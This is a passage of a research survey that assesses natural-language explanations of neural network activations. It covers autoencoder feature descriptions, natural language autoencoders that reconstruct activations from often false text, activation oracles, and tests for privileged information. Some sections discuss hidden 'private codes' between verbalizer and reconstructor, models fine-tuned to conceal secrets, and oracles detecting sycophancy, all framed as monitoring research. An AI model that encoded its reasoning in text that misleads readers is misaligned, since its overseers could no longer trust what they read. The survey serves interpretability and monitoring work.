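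Korznikov and colleagues later found a similar problem with partly random autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on real language models but kept each feature's direction close to its random starting point. Descriptions of these features scored 0.87, against 0.90 for normally trained autoencoders. In a separate test on artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although they reconstructed the data fairly well, explaining about 71 per cent of the variance.

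Other measures can separate some of these cases. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches features of image models to concepts labelled by people, and finds that scores drop sharply for untrained autoencoders and random activations. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, varying only the random starting point. On average, a feature reappeared in about three quarters of the other runs. Stable features, which nearly always reappeared, had better description scores and mattered more for the model's predictions than unstable ones, which almost never did. Descriptions of unstable features more often mentioned fragments of words, and GPT-5, given only the descriptions, could distinguish the two groups with 88 per cent accuracy.

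### What activates a unit and what it does

All of these scores compare a description with what activates a unit. A description can also cover the unit's effects, meaning how the network's output changes when only that unit's activation in the layer changes. Oikarinen and colleagues leave descriptions of effects out of their framework but consider them equally important.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires on text about business and competition and makes the model more likely to write about war. Neither the description of its inputs nor that of its effect on the output would be enough alone, but together they suggest that the feature promotes phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

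They tested descriptions of both triggers and effects. To test a description of triggers, they had a language model write five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first group had the higher average activation. This test is lenient. On the six-picture unit, "dogs" and "animals" would both pass, as long as the contrasting pictures showed no animals. To test a description of effects, they amplified the feature while the model wrote text, did the same with two other features, and asked a language model which of the three sets of texts matched the description. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

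For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, descriptions based on triggers passed the trigger test 86 per cent of the time, and those based on the words a neuron promotes passed 71 per cent of the time. On the effect test, for one set of features from another language model, Gemma 2, descriptions based on promoted words did better, passing 57 per cent of the time against 49 per cent for those based on triggers. Combining both kinds of evidence usually gave the best results. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also took 100 features for which each description had passed both tests, and compared the two descriptions of each feature. The descriptions were similar in 41 cases and had no clear relation in 13.

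A description that correctly identifies a neuron's triggers may therefore be a poor guide to which neurons to change. Huang and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 by transplanting activations. For example, they ran the model on "The year after 2023 is", but gave selected neurons the activations they have for "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons represent the year in a way that the model uses, the model should answer 2001. On most tasks, choosing neurons by how well OpenAI's descriptions of them had scored worked about as well as choosing them at random. Choosing them by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words worked much better. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing one neuron was enough, although Arora and colleagues later found that it was enough with their neuron for state capitals in Llama.

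Some newer scores take into account the effects of changing a feature. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses a score that measures how interpretable those effects are. *Circuit Insights* (2025) uses FADE, a set of four scores. One of them checks whether the described concept becomes more or less common in the model's output when researchers change the feature's activation, again with a language model as the judge.

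Looking at a feature's effects on the model's output can also reveal triggers that a dataset misses. Researchers call a feature "dead" if it never fires on any text in their dataset, so the description "never fires" would make no errors on that dataset. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features from Gemma 2 and worked out which words each one promotes or suppresses. They then built prompts from those words and from descriptions based on them. The prompts activated 62 per cent of the dead features in the model's main stream of activations, and 9 per cent of those in another part of the network. Often a single word after the start-of-text marker was enough to activate a feature.

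## Can a false description carry information about an activation?

A text can carry a lot of syntactic information about an activation even when almost all of its claims are false. The label "wild animals" did this for the six-picture unit. Natural language autoencoders, which produced the verbalizer text about the rabbit couplet, generate such text for real networks. Their training rewards text from which another model can rebuild the activation, whether or not the text is true.

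### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder pairs a verbalizer with a reconstructor, a second language model that turns the verbalizer's text back into an activation. Anthropic published the method in May 2026. Chalnev (2026) had independently described a similar pair that March in *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*. He found that its outputs were often plausible but usually guesses about the surrounding text rather than good descriptions of the activation.

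In Anthropic's version, both models start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes four or five short snippets. The reconstructor reads them and produces a guess at the original activation. If h is the activation, z the text and AR(z) the guess, training minimises

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

which is the squared distance between the activation and the guess. With h̄ for the average activation, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is

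FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement. It writes various texts, and training makes it more likely to write the kinds that lead to small reconstruction errors.

Plain copies of the model write nonsense at first, because they haven't been trained on activations in place of words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both models a warm start by training them on descriptions written by Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and described what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Claude saw only the text, so its descriptions are guesses about the activations. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reconstruction training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

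L doesn't reward the text for being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that it also doesn't require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. The warm start and a penalty for drifting too far from it keep the text in English. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check directly whether an explanation is accurate. Anthropic therefore counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

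### What the reconstruction score measures

A reconstruction score sets a lower limit on the mutual information between the texts and the activations, as Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. The limit can be far too low. In their example, an activation is equally likely to point in any of four directions, labelled north, east, south and west. The text "north or south" rules out half of the possibilities, but the reconstructor's best guess is then the average of north and south, which is zero. It would have guessed zero without any text, so the text doesn't improve the score.

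The table adds a verbalizer that always names the next direction clockwise, writing "east" when the activation points north.

| The verbalizer writes | True? | Mutual information | FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| the actual direction | always | 2 bits | 1 |
| the next direction clockwise | never | 2 bits | 1 |
| "north or south" or "east or west", whichever is right | always | 1 bit | 0 |
| "some direction" | always | 0 bits | 0 |

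The clockwise verbalizer is wrong every time, but a reconstructor trained alongside it learns to turn each answer back and makes no errors. The cautious verbalizer scores no better than an empty one, even though its answers are always right.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves the general result. Let σ be any reversible rule for rewriting texts. If the verbalizer AV applies σ to everything it writes, and the reconstructor undoes σ before reading, then

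(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

The round trip from activation to activation is unchanged, so any score that depends only on it is too. But a person who reads the rewritten text as ordinary English may form entirely different beliefs. Even a perfect reconstruction score therefore can't guarantee that a reader learns anything true.

Denamganaï measures the informativeness of an account separately, as −log of the share of activations it is true of. This is Carnap and Bar-Hillel's inf, with the frequency of activations in place of a logical probability. An ideal verbalizer would choose the most informative true account, but the loss L does not require the account to be true.

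The proof shows what can happen, but not how often. Denamganaï allows that reconstruction and truth could still be correlated in the autoencoders that training produces, and the warm start does bias the pair towards ordinary English.

### More informative and still mostly wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that explanations grow more informative during training. They used five tests, in settings where they could predict something the activation should encode, such as a text's topic or a user's occupation. A grader then tried to recover it from the explanation. Scores improved for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. The verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from 83 to 86 per cent on classifying texts.

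"Informative" here means roughly "rich in usable information", in Xu and colleagues' sense, and a mostly false text can be informative in this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also note that a language model given the original input would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests are mainly useful for comparing verbalizers with each other.

Lek and colleagues ran similar tests on the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. A language model answered questions about each text from the explanation alone, and picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates. The researchers separately checked the explanations' claims against the input text.

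| Model under study | Questions about the text answered correctly | Continuation picked correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79% | 98% | 93% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85% | 97% | 83% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 86% | 98% | 76% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83% | 99% | 76% |

"Unsupported" is broader than "false". At the line break in the couplet, the claim that the model plans to rhyme with "rabbit" would count as unsupported even if it is true, because the first line doesn't mention a rabbit.

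The explanations convey more than the general topic. Lek and colleagues paired texts like "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked who lent the book. After the warm start, the probability that the reader assigned to the right answer was typically two to three times as high with the right explanation as with the other text's explanation. After a few hundred steps of reconstruction training, it was three to eleven times as high.

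Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the false claims confabulations. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract and check the claims that the Opus 4.6 verbalizer made about its input. The text supported 64 per cent of claims about themes, 28 per cent of claims about entities such as named people, and 24 per cent of claims about details such as quotations. A quotation rules out nearly all possible texts, far more than a theme does, so the claims with the most content in the 1952 sense are the least reliable. Most of the false claims were still related to the input. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a real collection of such records that the text never mentions.

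The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat while reconstruction improved. But when Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models, confabulation got worse as reconstruction improved. FVE, a measure of reconstruction, had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.96 with a confabulation index, although half of that index consists of writing defects, such as unfinished sentences.

Descriptions don't seem to need false claims to be informative. Lek and colleagues also tried a reward that increases when a text narrows down the possible activations, even if their average stays the same, as "north or south" does. On Gemma-3-12B, 61 per cent of claims were unsupported or contradicted, compared with 78 per cent for their own version with the usual reward, and readers answered questions roughly as well with either version. The new reward doesn't require truth either, and most of the claims still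 lacked support.

### An autoencoder trained to start from falsehoods

In July 2026, Michael Zhang and Alex Turner reported a test of how much these explanations depend on Claude's initial guesses. They used Anthropic's code to train several autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, varying only the guesses.

In one version, every guess ended with the same sentence, a call for the destruction of Carthage. The verbalizer learned to add it to every explanation, but reconstruction training removed it within the first 100 of about 780 steps. A sentence that never changes has no mutual information with the activation, and it uses up part of a 150-token limit. So reconstruction training removes some uninformative text, but it selects text that varies with the activation, whether or not that text is true.

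In another version, Claude had to write false statements related to each text. One text advertised a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art. Claude wrote that arpilleras came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century, and that the workshop required silk, glue, scissors and plastic. But it correctly quoted the last word of the text, "wheat".

| | Normal start | False start |
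|---|---|---|
| FVE when the reconstructor reads Claude's guesses, after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Zhang and Turner call a claim plausible if it is true of the input text. For example, if the text is about greyhounds, the claim that it is about dogs is plausible. They avoid the word "true" because nobody had an independent account of the model's computation, and a claim that is wrong about the text could conceivably be right about the computation. Claude Opus 4.8 split the explanations of 1,000 new texts into claims and scored each claim's plausibility from 0 to 1, skipping any it couldn't judge.

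The two autoencoders reconstruct activations almost equally well, although one makes about a tenth as many plausible claims as the other. Denamganaï notes that they are not relabellings of each other, but says the result shows that training for reconstruction doesn't by itself select explanations a reader can take at face value. Training also made the false-start explanations slightly more plausible and the normal ones much less plausible.

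The false claims are misinformation by Floridi's definition, but for Carnap and Bar-Hillel they still have semantic content. On either view, the reconstruction score shows only that the explanations carry natural information about the activations. The score would be the same if the sentences in the explanations meant something different.

The experiment used only one small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's configuration, and a language model judged the claims. The judging looks sound for the normal version, since Lek and colleagues, using a different judge, found that the text supported about 7 per cent of claims from Anthropic's own Qwen autoencoder. But Qwen2.5-7B had the highest share of unsupported or contradicted claims of the four models they tested, so larger models may do better. The experiment also compares explanations that are 92 per cent implausible with ones that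 are 99 per cent implausible, so it doesn't show how well a mostly true text would reconstruct the activations.

### Why false text can work

Zhang and Turner suggest two explanations. One is that a few true fragments carry most of the information about the activation. Claude nearly always quoted the end of the text correctly, even when told to make things up, and the last paragraph of a typical explanation is about the last token. Removing that paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while removing the others barely affects it. When Zhang and Turner trained an autoencoder using only the last paragraph of each of Claude's guesses, it reached an FVE of 0.67.

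The other explanation is that the false claims vary systematically with the text. A reconstructor could learn that a description mentioning Portuguese fishing villages tends to come from a text about Latin American crafts, much as it could learn to turn "east" back into "north". A follow-up experiment fits both explanations. It started from a verbalizer trained to quote the last 64 tokens of the text. The verbalizer quoted very badly, but the FVE still reached 0.67. The passages it invented often had the right subject or tone, and usually the right last word.

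The evidence for true fragments is stronger. If the last token accounts for most of the score, the false claims around it may carry little information, and the high FVE is almost no evidence either way. The 0.7 per cent figure may also understate how much truth the explanations contain. A claim that correctly quotes the last token but mispredicts the next word could get a low score overall, even though the quotation is the part the reconstructor needs.

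Other results suggest that false claims do carry some information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from explanations one at a time. Deleting true claims increased the reconstruction error most, but deleting false claims related to the text increased it more than deleting unrelated ones. The differences were noisy. The FVE also fell substantially when they rewrote explanations to be coherent, which meant removing contradictory claims. Unlike Carnap and Bar-Hillel's ideal receiver, the reconstructor evidently uses contradictory text.

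The information could also lie in a private code, in which particular wordings stand for things they don't mean in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this. Paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. But Dingeto (2026) found in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* that models pass the reconstruction test both by conveying the gist and by using private codes. A claim that survives paraphrasing may still be false, because a careful paraphrase of a false claim is also false.

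### Picking out an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether a text picks out the right activation, not whether it describes what the activation does. In their hypothetical example, an explanation describes a state as firing on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. Those words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the activation. If so, the claim about softening bad news could be true, false or missing without changing the reconstruction score.

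The philosopher Gottlob Frege distinguished what an expression refers to from how the expression presents it. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first hints at how a model gets from Dallas to Austin. The two would score equally with a reconstructor that needed only the idea of Texas.

The Carthage result weakens one part of this argument. Under a length limit, training tends to remove words that don't affect the reconstruction, so a remark about the model's intentions that survives training probably does affect it. Šekrst and Geld anticipate this objection. They reply that the remark would raise the score by moving the reconstruction closer to the activation, and a false remark that moved it equally close would raise the score just as much. They read the deletion results the same way, saying that related falsehoods help because they produce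 a reconstruction close to the right activation. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the test didn't cover claims about what the model was doing.

Denamganaï tested whether explanations that identify a conversation also describe it accurately. For each of 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, a language model wrote short true accounts of the conversation and up to eight false versions of each, with one or two claims changed. Another language model read the verbalizer's explanation and had to choose the true account. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.62, barely above the 0.56 it got with an explanation from a different conversation. When the alternatives were accounts of other conversations, it scored 0.86. A model that read the conversation itself scored over 0.99 against the false versions. The explanations therefore helped identify which conversation an activation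 came from, but did little to distinguish true claims about that conversation from false ones.

### What the edit from rabbit to mouse shows

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' edit of the couplet's explanation from "rabbit" to "mouse" provides a different kind of evidence, because it depends on what the words mean. They also changed "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". If Δ is the difference between the two reconstructed activations, they changed the model's own activation as follows:

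h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength of the change. When α was 0.5 or higher, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were garbled. Replacing the activation entirely with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 at a different layer.

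If the autoencoder had swapped the meanings of "rabbit" and "mouse", its reconstruction score would have been just as good, but an edit in ordinary English would have shifted the rhyme in the wrong direction. The result is therefore evidence that these words had roughly their usual meanings for the reconstructor. It doesn't support the rest of the explanation, which included a quotation about wearing a white jacket that did not appear in the prompt. Anthropic uses that quotation as an example of a hallucination.

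The change might just have made the model more likely to write anything containing "mouse". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues addressed this with another edit. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. They then edited the explanation, changing only the idea of reward to that of penalty, and used the difference to change the activation. Odd answers became more common than after a random change to the activation. The setting is fragile, and the original behaviour did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

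Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captured the model's belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influences the choice, but point out that adding the difference may act like a new instruction that even numbers are penalised. The model could respond the same way whether the original state was a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a particular answer.

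## Does a description report on the network, or on its input and the model that wrote it?

A verbalizer's description often reflects the input or information already in the verbalizer, and its wording seldom shows which. For example, anyone who had read the rabbit couplet could call it playful. To find out whether a description contains information about the network, researchers have to compare it with what someone could have written without seeing the network's activations.

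### Subtracting the input

The problem with an off-target explanation is its low relative content, the amount a statement adds to what a reader already knows. Once the six-picture language includes the predicate "shows a pet", the statement "the first three pictures show pets and the others don't" contains 6 bits. For a reader who can see the pictures, its relative content is 0 bits, while that of "the unit fires on exactly the pets" is still 6 bits.

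Likewise, a description that the input text implies adds nothing to that text, however detailed the description is. This test is easier to pass than the comparison with the weights, to which no true claim about the activations could add anything. For example, a reader who has only the first line of the couplet can still learn from a description that the model plans to end on "rabbit".

If a verbalizer has inferred only the couplet's wording, any claim it makes about whether the activation represents the couplet's playfulness is a guess, because a network can discard some of the information in its input.

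Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information privileged if you can get it by inspecting a model's internals but not from outside, such as by prompting the model. By this definition, a description conveys privileged information only if it contains something you couldn't learn from the input text or by asking the model.

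### Answering without the activations

Li and colleagues tested two kinds of verbalizer. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into a copy of the model, without further training, and has the copy complete a phrase. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a copy to answer questions about the activations for a whole text. They tested both on an existing benchmark, in which the target model processes a phrase that mentions something such as a country, an athlete or a product, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency, the athlete's sport or the product's manufacturer. For comparison, they had an ordinary copy of the model answer the same questions from the phrase alone.

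| Average accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Patchscopes came last even though it had one attempt for each layer of the verbalizer and any correct attempt counted. Its score was also unstable, rising to 0.49 when the researchers ran the Llama jobs one after another instead of in parallel. LIT beat the text-only baseline on athletes' sports, 0.84 to 0.76, but lost on foods' countries of origin, 0.45 to 0.58. The equal averages show that success on this benchmark is no evidence of privileged information, though given these differences they don't prove that LIT ignored the activations.

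A verbalizer could succeed by recovering the input from the activations (text inversion) and answering from that. Li and colleagues showed that this is feasible. They trained a model to reconstruct the input from all of one layer's activations, which it did almost word for word. An ordinary Llama that read only these reconstructions again averaged 0.64. Reconstructions from a single activation kept the structure but lost details. For example, "May 2, 2003" became "September 23, 2003".

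*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses these two steps as its method. One model turns an activation into text without access to the question, and a separate model answers the question from that text. The question therefore can't influence the text, but even a perfect reconstruction of the activation contains no information that isn't already in the input.

### Facts that only one model knows

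A better test needs facts that are in the target model and nowhere else. Li and colleagues invented 72 people, each with a home country and a favourite food, drink, kind of music, sport and board game. They trained the target on about 36,000 biographies and interviews of these people, then gave it the text "My name is" followed by one of the names. The verbalizer had to supply that person's facts from the resulting activations.

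The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy across the six kinds of fact for Llama. The last row is for the reversed experiment, which uses an enlarged set of 200 people.

| Facts | Who had learned them | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical for the person's name | target | 0–0.36 | 0–0.42 | 0.01–0.72 |
| Shuffled among the people | target | 0–0.03 | 0–0.27 | 0–0.08 |
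| Entirely made up, as are the names | target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Entirely made up, as are the names | verbalizer | – | 0.24–0.50 | 0.12–0.45 |

In the typical facts, Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket, so it is often possible to guess well from the name alone. After shuffling, he comes from France and likes skiing. When LIT read activations from a target model that had learned the shuffled facts, it named the right country 3 per cent of the time and the country typical for the name 94 per cent of the time. Patchscopes scored 0.27 for board games, probably because it had many attempts. An ordinary model with as many attempts but no activations scored 0.19.

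In the third version, people have names like Thexyx Wyryx, live in countries like Lumina and eat dishes like Braiseroast. The target completed sentences about these facts with an accuracy of 0.50 to 0.92 across six kinds of fact, but both verbalizers scored 0 on all six. The facts may not have been in the activations at all, since reading a name doesn't require a model to retrieve the person's favourite drink. With the enlarged set, which had at most ten possible answers for each kind of fact, a simple classifier trained on the activations scored only 0.18 to 0.38. A verbalizer would also have scored 0 for appropriately answering "I don't know".

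The last row shows a clearer failure. The verbalizer had been trained on the made-up world and the target had not, so a verbalizer that faithfully read the target's activations would score 0. The verbalizers' accuracies were 0.12 to 0.50. Presumably each verbalizer recognised the name and filled in the rest from its training. Some correct answers may have been lucky guesses from a short list, but either way the information didn't come from the target. The correct answers were true of the made-up world but didn't explain the network.

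The experiments used models with about 8 billion weights, and larger ones might behave differently. But the same problem has appeared with real knowledge. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) studied activation oracles, which are verbalizers that answer free-form questions. They asked whether the Chinese model Qwen was hiding information about topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The oracle was a retrained Qwen, so it already contained information about these topics. On some prompts, its answers revealed more without activations than with them. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), recommends running every oracle without activations as a standard check.

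A verbalizer's training can also make it leave things out. *When activation oracles learn not to read* reports that oracles fine-tuned on a concept failed to name it in another model's activations, although the concept was still detectable inside the oracles. They were usually confident in their wrong answers.

### Do later oracles read more than the text?

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers on about a million examples of varied tasks. They recreated the test with shuffled facts, using 100 invented people. On open models, accuracy rose from about 5 per cent for an untrained verbalizer to about 14 per cent. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35 per cent, but the choice of training tasks made no clear difference on that model. They did not use the version with made-up names and facts, on which the earlier verbalizers had scored 0.

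Whether 14 per cent is a good result depends on how much information about the invented people the targets' activations contained. The targets correctly answered over 80 per cent of open questions about these people, but only about 55 per cent of yes/no questions, which is close to chance. Karvonen and colleagues say this suggests that the activations may not represent the facts robustly.

A cleaner test runs the same text through several models. If the descriptions differ in the way the models do, the difference can't have come from the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested three copies of a model, each fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. A verbalizer trained only on the original model gave a different answer for each copy, even though the text was the same. This is good evidence that the descriptions carry information beyond the input,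 at least for one narrow kind of secret that was planted deliberately.

Another test keeps a fragment of text fixed and changes what came before it. Jakkli and colleagues gave Qwen problems that were either complete, such as one stating a swimming pool's length and width, or missing a needed fact. They found 54 fragments, such as "No, because it's a", that appeared in Qwen's reasoning about both the complete and incomplete versions. They gave the oracle only the fragment's activations and asked whether information was missing. For 53 of the 54 fragments, it gave the same answer for both versions, and it never identified what was missing.

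In the same study, the oracle explained why a model was about to go back on its reasoning better than both a language model that saw only the nearby words and one that also saw the user's prompt. But when the researchers changed the earlier reasoning, all of the oracle's correct new answers repeated a keyword from just before the fragment.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that some of the poor results come from how researchers score oracles. Qwen-based oracles tend to answer "No" to everything. When asked whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear, the original oracle was right only half the time. But it leaned further towards "Yes" when that was the right answer, and scoring it on this leaning gave an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their improved oracle was also considerably better at distinguishing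 identical words from different contexts.

Bauer and colleagues report a more worrying result in a footnote. A model trained on the same tasks, but given the preceding text instead of the activations, performed about as well as the oracle. They ran this experiment early in the project and don't consider it strong evidence. If the result held on every task, an oracle could still show whether a particular activation contains some piece of information, but it would be no better than the text for monitoring a model.

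### Models that explain themselves

Another way to look for privileged information is to compare a model's explanations of itself with another model's explanations of it. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained explainer models to predict the results of experiments on a target model. In one experiment, they give the target the prompt "Paris is the capital of" but replace some of its activations with those for "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether the target's answer changes, and to what.

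After training, Qwen3-8B exactly predicted its own results 64 per cent of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, with the same training, predicted Qwen's results 54 per cent of the time. Another experiment tested whether the models could predict how removing a hint such as "Hint: A" from a multiple-choice question would affect Qwen's answer. Qwen was right 83 per cent of the time, and Llama 58 per cent. Without training, Qwen scored only 5 per cent on the first task and 9 per cent on the second, so a model needs training to make use of whatever access it has to itself when it reports on itself.

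Close relatives can share a model's advantage in describing its own features. Llama-3-8B described the features of Llama-3.1-8B as well as that model did, while Qwen did worse. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B also did worse, but it improved a great deal when Li, Guo and colleagues first trained a conversion between the two models' activations. They suggest that performance depends on how similar the explainer's activations are to the target's. If so, a model explains itself well partly because its activations need no conversion.

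Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that results of this kind don't prove introspection, because privileged access is necessary for it but not sufficient. In an earlier study, a model predicted its own behaviour better than an equally informed outsider could, but they point out that it might just have simulated its own response, without representing any of its internal states as such. The same could be true of Qwen, which could work out what it would answer without a hint.

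They also found that some tests don't establish privileged access. In one test, models had to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input, before any layer of the model had processed it, did as well or better, so the labels could be predicted from the text even though they were computed from activations.

The second criticism matters more for grading explanations. An explanation can be informative about a network whether or not its author introspects. But if it can be predicted as well from the input as from the network, it adds no information about the network.

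### Added information in written rationales

Researchers had already tried to measure added information in rationales, the reasons a model or person writes down for an answer. In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) give the example of the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator". The sentence "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" predicts the answer perfectly but gives no reason for it. Scores that measure how well a rationale helps a reader guess the answer therefore rate such sentences highly.

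REV uses such a restatement as its baseline, b. It trains one model to predict the answer y from b alone, and another to predict it from b and the rationale r. If these models give the answer probabilities g′[b](y) and g[r, b](y), the score is

REV = log g[r, b](y) − log g′[b](y)

The average of this quantity over many examples estimates the usable information that the rationale adds to the baseline. If the answer's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the rationale adds 0.85 bits. A restatement scores about 0, and a rationale that points to another answer scores below 0. On a set of common-sense questions, rationales written by people scored highest and restatements scored low, although restatements scored high on two older measures.

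*RORA* (2024) objects that this baseline contains the answer. If the first model copies the answer and gives it a probability of 0.99, even a perfect rationale can add no more than 0.015 bits. But if the baseline contains too little, a rationale can score well through repetition.

The same measure could apply to a verbalizer's descriptions, but the baseline would have to change with the question.

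| What we want to know | What the baseline must include |
|---|---|
| Does a rationale justify an answer? | the question and the answer, without making the answer trivial to copy |
| Does a description go beyond the input? | the input text |
| Does it come from the target, or from the verbalizer's own knowledge? | the input text and the same verbalizer's description without activations |
| Is the information privileged? | all of these, and what the target reveals when prompted |

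Someone would also have to choose what the description should help predict. Something that readers can't learn from the text alone, such as how the target's answer will change if researchers replace an activation, is a better choice than the topic of the text.

Subtracting a baseline removes off-target information, but false descriptions can still score above zero. Chen and colleagues note that a rationale for a wrong answer can have a positive score if it adds new information supporting that answer. Likewise, the clockwise verbalizer, which is always wrong, adds 2 bits to a text that doesn't mention direction, provided the reader knows how to correct the verbalizer's errors.

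## Why is an explanation's truth hard to check independently?

Checking an explanation independently means comparing it with facts about the network learned in some other way. Floridi's measure requires such facts, and Lundgren's jury lacks them when two witnesses disagree. Researchers can read and change every activation in a network, so they don't lack data. But to test an explanation, they have to turn words like "pets" or "Texas" into inputs to try or activations to change, and they often use the explanation itself to decide how.

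### What a test borrows from the explanation

The wording of a description can decide which inputs count as evidence for it. Someone who tests the label "dogs" on the six-picture unit using only pictures of dogs and mountains never tries the cat picture that would expose the error. Vague wording causes a similar problem, because a tester who favors the label "pets" can count a rabbit as a pet if the unit fires on it and as a farm animal if it doesn't.

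A test can also depend on the language model that wrote the description. OpenAI used GPT-4 both to write descriptions and to predict activations from them, and Heap and colleagues also used a single model for both jobs. A model that consistently misused a word, as the clockwise verbalizer does, could then predict activations correctly from a label that misled human readers. Using a different model for the predictions helps only if it doesn't misuse words in the same way, and it might, because language models learn from much the same text. These tests still use the network's real activations, so a description that doesn't help the model predict them will score badly.

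A causal test of an explanation has to assume where in the network the concepts it mentions are represented. Arora and colleagues had to decide which neurons represented "Texas" before they could suppress them. If suppressing those neurons hadn't changed the model's answer, they couldn't have told whether the model gets to "Austin" without using Texas as an intermediate step or whether they had picked the wrong neurons.

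### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction is the most developed theory of such tests. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a common language for interpretability, partly to avoid "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings. Under this theory, a network runs an algorithm if changing a step of the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

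*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of objects, and the right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm for the task checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results.

To test whether a network runs this algorithm, researchers take two inputs, a base and a source. For example, the base might be two circles followed by a star and a moon. Its first pair matches and its second doesn't, so the algorithm's answer is "no". The source has a matching second pair. If we replace the algorithm's result for the base's second pair with its result for the source's, both pairs count as matching and the answer becomes "yes". To do the same to the network, researchers run it on the source, copy the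 activations that supposedly stand for "the second pair matches", and paste them into its run on the base. The swap succeeds if the network also outputs "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that succeed.

Networks seldom keep a variable in a neat set of neurons, so researchers usually translate the activations first. Let φ be a reversible function, called an alignment map, that turns a layer's activations h into a new list of numbers. The swapped activations are then

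h_new = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with the chosen entries taken from φ(h_source))

Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the matching task, no sets of neurons fitted the algorithm directly, but rotating a layer's activations was enough to reveal it.

Researchers find φ by training. They first decide which layer to use and how many entries will stand for each variable, then adjust φ until the swaps give the answers the algorithm predicts. They score φ on swaps it wasn't trained on, but training is still a search for a φ that makes the hypothesis true.

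### When every algorithm fits

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves, under five assumptions, that this search can always succeed if φ may be any reversible function. For any algorithm for a task and any network that solves that task, some such φ matches the two perfectly.

| Assumption | How plausible it is |
|---|---|
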